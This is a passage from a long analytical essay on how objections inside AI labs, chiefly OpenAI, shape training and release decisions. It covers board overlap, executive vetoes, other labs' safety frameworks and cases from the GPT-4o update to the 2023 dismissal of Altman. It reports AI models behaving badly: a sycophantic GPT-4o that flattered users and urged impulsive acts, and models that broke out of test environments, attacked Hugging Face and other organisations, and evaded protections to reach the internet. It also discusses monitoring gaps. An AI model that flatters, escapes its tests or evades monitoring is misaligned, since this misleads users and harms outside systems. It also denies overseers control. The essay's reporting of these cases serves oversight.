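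The critics' other complaint is that the two boards have nearly the same members. Before Christiano joined, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company, for instance, is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform Poe. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that buys OpenAI's products.

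These ties don't show that any director has put business before safety, and directors who know the industry may ask better questions. But the overlap makes it awkward for the SSC to halt a release, because its members may be overruling a decision that some of them already discussed as directors of the company. The agreements require annual training for directors who serve on both boards. Training can remind them which duty applies, but they will still have made up their minds in the earlier meeting.

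Completely separate boards wouldn't remove the financial interest either. The Foundation owns a stake in the company that critics value at close to $200 billion, so a delay that hurts the company also reduces what the Foundation can give away. A director could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay.

A lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. His reply, which is close to OpenAI's position, was that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The critics think this ignores the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. That reading is harsh, because the question was about research staff, and the Foundation could supervise 200 safety staff without employing its own. Taylor later said that Christiano's experience would strengthen the committee's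 work, and the OpenAI Foundation describes the SSC as governing safety practices across all of OpenAI. These statements don't address the narrower complaint that part-time directors need somebody to check the company's reports for them.

### Executives who can veto a training run

OpenAI's clearest one-person veto applies to training. 卜 reports that, under the September 2026 guidelines that introduced the dissenting report, the leaders who can each stop a frontier training run include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

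The head of safety could use a veto over training to prevent a run that would have made a model more dangerous, but not to withhold a model that has finished training. Stopping a run does delay any product that depends on it. The company has also promised customers less at that stage than it will have by launch, so a leader who expects to oppose a release has good reason to object to the training run.

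The guidelines also provide for pauses that nobody has to argue for. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the run stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on that case.

OpenAI described a similar rule for its monitoring system in August. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, so an engineer who is unsure should get a pause, whereas the engineers at Thiokol had to show that Challenger's seals would fail.

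A veto may be less valuable than it looks if it affects who gets the job. For example, a head of safety with no veto who notices 60 percent of dangerous runs and persuades the chief executive to stop half of those would prevent 30 percent. If the job came with a veto, the chief executive might prefer a more accommodating candidate who notices only 25 percent. Even if that person vetoed every dangerous run they noticed, they would stop fewer. The veto might instead attract a better candidate, who would refuse a job without real authority. Which effect is stronger depends on who makes the appointment and how much they want someone who can stop them.

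The three executives may also be less independent than their separate titles suggest. OpenAI has moved safety into its research organisation, so the head of safety may report to someone whose team wants the run to continue. OpenAI holds the senior leader in charge of a run responsible for the run's safety case and for the response to any incident, and considers this in performance reviews. That rewards caution, but it could also tempt a leader to treat a borderline incident as too minor to record.

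The SSC also has a role here, since it is supposed to have access to the safety cases. A member could learn about a disputed run months before the resulting model came up for release. The guidelines alone are not evidence that anyone has vetoed a run.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are broadly similar in structure to OpenAI's framework, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the 2025 versions. All three companies test for dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set capability level. They differ more in who makes the release decision.

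Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's tests and safeguards were adequate. The officer was a staff member who made sure the company followed the policy, and whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held the post at the time. If both people had to approve, the officer had a veto in practice. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so its current rules may differ.

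A founder could use a veto over a release more easily than most employees, because colleagues respect him and the chief executive would find him hard to dismiss. But he also has a large financial interest in the company's success. An outsider would have less to lose from a delay, though he might not learn about a problem until late.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust had less direct roles. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually elect a majority. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead with a model that needed this review. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. A trustee who objected to a release could warn the people making the decision and later choose different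 directors, but could not block the launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The best-known result of Anthropic's process is that Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than the company's earlier models. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a level at which its policy required them. It presented the safeguards as a precaution and didn't say whether one person had pressed for them.

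Google DeepMind relies on internal committees. Under its 2025 framework, a developer has to make a safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level for misuse, and an appropriate corporate body has to find the case adequate before general release. The bodies DeepMind named that year included its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which should help a dissenter. But the framework contains no voting rule for the councils, so a member can't tell from it whether one objection would be enough to stop a release.

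Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves the release decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for further tests or require more safeguards. Microsoft's framework from the same month assigns the decision to executive officers or their delegates. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its 2025 policy to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger, such as cyberattacks. A worried engineer could go to that person, but xAI did not promise that the owner could stop a release.

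The table covers the published rules. For labs other than OpenAI it uses their 2025 policies, which may since have changed.

| Body | Binding or advisory | Who appoints and removes | Can one member veto? | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advisory on releases | Company leadership | No | No public case of a member stopping a release |
| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Binding, unless the SSC or the board intervenes | The board, for the chief executive | Yes | Training pauses in 2026, but OpenAI did not name who decided |
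| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Binding | The Foundation's board | Voting rule not public | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays through questions |
| OpenAI: senior reviewers of training | Binding on training runs only | Company leadership | Yes | None public |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Binding | The board, for the chief executive; the company designates the officer | Apparently, if both must approve | Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 |
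| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advisory on releases | Existing trustees choose new ones | No | No public case of stopping a release |
| Google DeepMind: review councils | Binding on models that reach a critical level | Not set out in the framework | Not set out in the framework | An internal committee helped shape the release of AlphaFold |
| Meta: leadership team | Binding | Not set out in the framework | Not set out in the framework | None in the framework |
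| Microsoft: executive officers or delegates | Binding | Ordinary company management | Not set out in the framework | None in the framework |
| xAI: risk owners | Not clear | The company | No such power in the policy | None in the policy |

Almost everyone in the table who can stop a release or training run alone is a senior executive. A tester, outside adviser or ordinary committee member has to persuade one of them. That may be easier than persuading a whole committee, because the dissenter can take the evidence to the executive most likely to understand it. At OpenAI, someone worried about a technical flaw in a training run could take it to the chief scientist, even if the head of research had dismissed it.

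Most of these executives also depend on the chief executive for their jobs, so an officer who blocks one launch may be out of the job before the next. Members of the SSC are safer because the company's management can't dismiss them. They also belong to a board that can replace the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. But removing a chief executive may not last. OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

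## Warnings inside AI labs that did not change the decision in time

At OpenAI, objections have reached decision-makers too late, or reached them in time but been outweighed by other evidence or a launch date. All the cases in this section come from OpenAI because a lawsuit and several leaks have exposed its internal arguments, so they don't show that its rivals listen better.

### The GPT-4 test in India

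OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not report this to OpenAI's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter.

OpenAI director Tasha McCauley heard about Microsoft's test in India almost by accident, when an employee stopped her after a meeting to ask whether she had heard of "the breach" there. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz quotes this account from a New Yorker article. He also quotes Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, who recalled that "it just was kind of completely ignored". Hilton could have meant the safety review or Microsoft's decision to skip it.

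The employee could object without having any opinion about how dangerous the model was, because the question was whether the safety board had approved the test, and anyone with access to the board's records could have checked that in minutes. But Microsoft had already gone ahead with the test in India, so even a director who fully agreed could not have prevented it. What McCauley learned could still affect how the directors judged Altman. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags behind their decision to dismiss him in November 2023.

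The directors could have relied less on luck by asking for a list of every test with outside users and the date the safety board approved it. A missing date would have revealed the problem that the employee reported to McCauley. The list would also have exposed another problem that Hagey describes. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

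A list can only show that a review was skipped. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to make approval a condition of access, for example by keeping each new model on servers that only the safety board could open to outside users. If Microsoft already had its own copy of the model, OpenAI would have needed a contract that penalized Microsoft heavily for skipping the review.

A review might not have stopped the test anyway. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so the early reviews were probably rough. Mowshowitz thinks the test did lasting harm by helping put Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, into the data that later models learn from. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in a report that described the test, according to Windows Central's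 *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

### The disputed clearance for GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described a different episode in a video deposition that the jury in Musk's lawsuit saw in May 2026. She said Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she said "No".

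*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that he and Altman were saying different things. To be safe, she made sure that the safety board reviewed the model.

Peters does not name the model. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a similar account of GPT-4 Turbo, but with a different outcome. He contended that Altman falsely told others the model didn't need a safety review and released it without one, according to Piedmont Exedra. If Murati and Molo were describing the same model, one of them is wrong about the review. Murati's account is better evidence because she testified under oath about something she did herself, while Molo was asking an expert witness to assume facts he hoped to prove. The expert, David Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500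 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

By Murati's account, the objection succeeded. She needed a reason to doubt what Altman had told her and enough seniority to question the company's top lawyer, but no evidence about the model's risks. A junior tester who heard the same claim from a manager might not have dared to check it, and probably couldn't have sent the model for review.

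OpenAI could protect that tester by treating an exemption as invalid until the person who granted it has signed it, and by letting everyone working on the launch read it. Only the safety board should be able to grant one, because a lawyer can say whether a contract requires a review, but that doesn't settle whether the model needs one.

There may be an innocent explanation, such as a misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon, and Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI. In cross-examination, Molo told Altman that Murati, Toner, McCauley and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had all testified that he lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He attributed his 2023 dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. OpenAI argued more broadly that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor,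 according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither outlet reports a specific answer from Altman about India or GPT-4 Turbo.

Written records protect a dissenter only if they are accurate. When OpenAI was creating its "capped profit" company, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit and, according to notes from the time, voted against it. According to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes, a lawyer warned that his dissent might invite an investigation, and the minutes then listed him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. That vote concerned the company's structure, not a model, but anyone who dissents on a release committee has the same reason to check the minutes.

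### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt "slightly off"

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

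According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had four main kinds of check before such a launch.

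| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model behaved in practice | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious people, plus questions on topics such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B tests | How a small number of users reacted to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

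The company then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Users' reactions were poor evidence about sycophancy because people often like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also measured thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to win approval did well in them.

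Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers say "slightly off" three times as often about a faulty update as about a sound one. Their comment raises the chance of a fault from 10 to 25 percent. If good A/B results are four times as common for sound updates as for faulty ones, they lower the chance to about 8 percent, and launching looks reasonable. But if users like a sycophantic model as much as a sound one, good results aren't evidence either way, and the chance stays at 25 percent. Someone who objected to the launch could have accepted every number in the A/B test and disputed only what it measured.

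OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A feeling that something is off is hard for a colleague to investigate and can be hard for the tester to trust. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that odd models are common during development and that people can convince themselves that one is good or bad. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of other signals to check before the release.

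A small experiment might have been enough to change the decision. The testers could have written 50 messages in which a user proposes a foolish plan and sent them to the old and new versions. If the old version had endorsed 10 of the plans and the new one 30, the testers would have had numbers to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI researchers were already working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

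After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, relying on qualitative judgements even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain models before launch. It concluded that no launch is really "small", which matters because its main safety process lets small updates through without a full review.

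The promise would have helped the testers in April, but OpenAI has not said how many of them have to object, who decides whether their doubts are serious enough, or how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. In the example above, three quarters of the updates that testers call "slightly off" are sound, so blocking every one would be wasteful. A better rule would be to hold the update for a day or two while someone runs a test designed around the tester's complaint. If the tester can't describe anything to test, the company still has to make a judgement.

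### Emails about monitoring, and a release date

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in 2026 to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They were worried about how OpenAI would measure how advanced the models were and keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the opening of the New York Times investigation that revealed the email exchange.

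The New York Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warning and that executives cited the schedule. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. It isn't clear whether the tests they complained about were the ones that later went wrong.

They were right about the general weakness, though. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not monitor its models' reasoning during the evaluations involved in the incident. The employees could have made their case by listing the tests that were running without a monitor, without having to predict an attack. An executive could have checked that list the same day.

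The reply to the employees contained no objection to their facts. The executives seem to have decided that the release date mattered more, and further evidence of weak monitoring would not have addressed their concern about the date. The employees might have done better to estimate how long the extra monitoring would take, because an open-ended demand for better security is easier to refuse than a request for a three-day delay.

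A rule that no test may start without a working monitor would have taken the decision away from people with a deadline. But monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The company would also have needed a rule to pause the test until someone explained such activity. The 30-minute rule for security alarms that OpenAI described in August is similar.

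The two emails were part of a longer argument. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that employees said staff had been raising concerns about the tests for months, and that OpenAI either ignored them or acted too slowly. They also said that its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

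Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company takes every safety report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said OpenAI was improving its practices as models became more capable, but recognised that it had to move faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who harshly criticised the company's security, told the New York Times that the other companies were not much better.

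Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily learn how OpenAI's technology worked, partly because the company kept most of its code in one place, where anybody with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff left these conversations thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

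OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls, and a spokeswoman said that it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, the month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The timing suggests that the company acted because of a public failure, after years of complaints had not led it to do so, though it also faced more sophisticated threats by then and may have had other reasons.

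Outsiders who found faults had some of the same difficulties, and one case shows how much the choice of recipient can matter. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a fault that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Their report sat in the official bug bounty programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly. They responded promptly and passed it to the right engineers. An employee with a warning may likewise do better to take it to the engineer who runs the test than to use the official channel.

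By late September, researchers' objections were having more effect. OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had got past new protections and reached the internet, and it paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns, 凤凰网 reported. This was a much bigger concession than the two employees had asked for. Unlike those employees, who were warning about something that hadn't happened yet, the researchers could point to a recent, embarrassing failure.

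### How long testers have

Having too little time makes all of these problems worse. Given a month, a tester can run an experiment to check a suspicion, and a team can wait for a missing monitor. The clearest public figures are still from April 2025, when OpenAI's testers complained of having days instead of the six months they had for GPT-4. They are more than a year and a half old and may no longer be accurate. The 2026 reports about the two employees describe pressure to finish quickly but don't say how many days they had.

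The GPT-4 testers found some worrying capabilities only after two months, so a shorter test could have missed them. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that takes testers 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. The middle column shows their chance of finding it before the test ends. The last column shows how likely the model is to have the ability when testers have found nothing, assuming that one model in ten has such an ability.

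| Length of test | Chance of finding the ability | Chance that it is there if testers found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 11% | 9.0% |
| 30 days | 39% | 6.3% |
| 6 months | 95% | 0.6% |

A week of clean results lowers the risk only from 10 percent to 9 percent. A dissenter who hears that "testing found nothing" can therefore ask, without any evidence that the model is dangerous, how likely the test was to find the problem if it existed. The executives may have a good answer, since automated tests can do in an hour what once took a person several days, and a week of testing in 2026 may cover more than a week did in 2023.

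More testers can also make up for some of the lost time. If three teams search independently, their chance of finding the ability in a week rises to about 30 percent. The GPT-4o update is an extreme example, because its sycophancy became obvious within two days of OpenAI releasing it to everyone. Giving volunteers early access also adds testers, but on a smaller scale. It suits faults that show up in ordinary conversations, but it is a dangerous way to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

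Outside evaluators depend on the company for both access to a model and time to test it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's main safety framework provides for third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards, but its newer Frontier Governance Framework says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The newer framework is the one that California can enforce, and it offers little support to anyone who thinks outside evaluators need another two weeks.

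On 12 September 2026, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If the company does this, evaluators could start work during training instead of fitting everything into the days before a launch. The promise was soon in doubt. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had worked closely with outside organisations. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied wrongdoing and said that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, or to give outside evaluators much less access.

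## What gives an ignored dissenter leverage

Once executives have heard an objection and decided to launch anyway, the dissenter can keep arguing or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who might leave, so the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people to complain.

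A director can also vote to dismiss the chief executive, and an employee can go to a regulator or the press. The prospect of any of these steps can change a decision if the lab believes the dissenter will act and the step would hurt the lab more than the delay the dissenter wants.

A dissenter can gain as much leverage by asking for a shorter delay as by being harder to replace. Suppose a researcher asks for a ten-day delay that would cost the lab $40 million, and losing her would cost it $150 million. If executives think there is a 10 percent chance that she will resign over the launch, ignoring her has an expected cost of $15 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so they launch. They should wait only if they put the chance above 27 percent. A three-day delay would cost $12 million, so they should agree to it if they put the chance above 8 percent.

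Executives may also worry that giving in once will encourage other employees to make threats. A dissenter whose threat works never has to carry it out, so in most of the public cases the threat failed or nobody made one in time.

### Four directors against the staff and investors

OpenAI's directors had the strongest formal power of all in November 2023, because they could dismiss the chief executive. They also had no duty to put investors first, which strengthened their position, according to Fortune (2023). On 16 November, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed a document removing Sam Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told him the next day. By 21 November he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

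OpenAI's board did not dismiss Sam Altman to stop a release. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight. One of her concerns was the disputed safety clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". The jury found in May 2026 that Elon Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle who was right about Altman.

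The directors had plenty of evidence but shared very little of it. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering material and had written a 52-page document at the board's request, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. In their public announcement, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, had no warning of the dismissal. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* reports that he called the episode "amateur city" and testified that board members gave him no details when he asked which incidents their statement referred to.

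The directors may have had good reason to say little. Some of their evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer they had just made interim chief executive, and publishing it might have exposed her. But because they said so little, employees had to choose between backing a popular leader and accepting an unexplained accusation. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board heard reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

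Murati could have vouched for the decision. According to Toner, she instead told the directors that she didn't want to stay on as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" it, while they were relying on her to do that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn’t realize that she was the wind." Murati was later the first to sign a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to quit. She has said that her complaints about Altman were entirely about management, which need not mean she wanted the board to dismiss him. The directors seem not to have found out beforehand whether she did.

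The employees' threat met both conditions for leverage. Losing nearly everyone would have destroyed the company, and the staff had little to lose by leaving because Microsoft had offered to hire them. The American Bazaar reports Nadella's testimony that Microsoft finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours. The directors had no comparable offer to make. They discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over leadership of OpenAI, but Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it.

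The letter probably overstated how many people wanted Altman back for his own sake. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he believed the company would be destroyed if he didn't. After he changed sides, the other three directors behind the dismissal could no longer present it as the board's settled view.

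In *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026), Sutskever blames the ouster's failure on a rushed process, inexperienced directors and poor legal advice. Better preparation would have helped but might not have been enough. Microsoft had put $13 billion into the company, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that his group discussed 14 possible directors for a board under a returning Altman and rejected at least two, though he described this as making suggestions.

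The directors might have met less resistance if they had demanded something smaller, such as a signed safety approval before each release, because few employees would have resigned over that. But McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, and a smaller remedy that relied on his reports would not have fixed that. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now ask for a delay without trying to remove anyone, which is a far more credible threat.

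### What resignations have achieved

Most employees who object to a release can't dismiss anyone, but they can leave. The table compares four people who left a lab between 2024 and late 2026 and explained why in public or in court.

| Who left | What they wanted | What the lab did next |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | More of the company's effort to go into safety and security | Disbanded the team he had led, then set up a board safety committee that included Altman |
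| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI, late 2024 | To keep working on the risks of very advanced AI | Had already decided to dissolve her team, and offered its members the chance to find other jobs in the company |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | No specific change | No request to compare it with |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation | Replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to |

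None of the four made their departure conditional on a particular release. An executive who wanted to keep Leike would have had to change the company's priorities, which is much harder than postponing a launch. Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, wrote in his farewell letter about how hard it is to act on one's values. The letter may have moved colleagues, but it contained no specific request that Anthropic could agree to.

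The order of events can also mislead. OpenAI created its safety committee less than two weeks after Leike left, but the company was also dealing with other departures and bad publicity that month. Robinson's essay, by contrast, appeared on 3 October 2026, days after OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and published stricter rules for training. His public criticism can't have caused either decision, although what he said inside the company might have contributed.

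When Robinson left, OpenAI also lost an experienced safety employee. According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. That experience gives outsiders reason to take his criticism seriously. But he can no longer question new safety reports from inside OpenAI, and the company can choose a successor who is easier to satisfy.

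The Next Web reported that OpenAI's head of safety Johannes Heidecke, ethics lead Chloé Bakalar and chief futurist Josh Achiam also left in 2026, but did not report that any of them had made a demand. The same article described the break-up of the preparedness team, which OpenAI later denied having disbanded. Senior departures during a reorganisation are weak evidence of protest, since people also leave for better jobs or because their own jobs have changed.

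Departures hurt a lab more when the people who leave build a competitor. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence after he left in 2024. This should make OpenAI more eager to keep its dissenters. But another rival also adds to the pressure to launch quickly, which can make the original problem worse.

Shares in the company make people reluctant to hurt it, even after they leave. Achiam testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. In 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, and one of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose money if Musk won. Outsiders may find such a person more believable because he risks his own money by speaking out. A lab should likewise take a resignation threat more seriously from someone who would lose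 a lot by leaving.

### The dispute over adult mode

Advisers, staff and investors objected to OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. This is the best-documented recent case of OpenAI dropping a release that people inside the company had opposed, although it involved a product feature rather than the launch of a frontier model.

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced an expert council on well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising, asking questions and helping define healthy use of AI. Within hours of the council's introduction, Altman announced the erotica plan on X without telling his staff first. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, all eight members objected. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access, and one said OpenAI risked creating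 a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead regardless.

The worry about minors was easy to check. At one point OpenAI's age-detection system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have let through up to 12 million of the around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

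Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in January after a leave of absence. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* (2026). She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

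Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements whether it retaliated. An executive can oppose a product and also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a real complaint as a pretext to remove a critic. Colleagues who know no more than the public may still decide that objecting is dangerous. A lab could reduce that fear by having someone outside the chain of command review the dismissal of anyone who recently objected to a launch.

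The product never launched. OpenAI postponed it in early March, saying it wanted to focus on other work and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to make models write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios, and that some investors thought the profit would be too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation. In September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

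The Next Web thinks the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is plausible, since unanimous objections from eight experts had not changed the plan in January. But the investors may have been concerned about the same harm the advisers had described, which had become a financial risk. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among the main risks to its business in the week it shelved the feature. Beiermeister and the council may have helped to stop the feature, but it had so many problems that OpenAI might have dropped it without them.

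### Who the law protects

A dissenter who has lost the argument inside the lab can report the problem to someone else. Since 2026, employees of frontier labs have had more legal protection for doing so, though the rules differ between California and the European Union.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 for breaches of the EU's AI Act |
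| Who | Mainly staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
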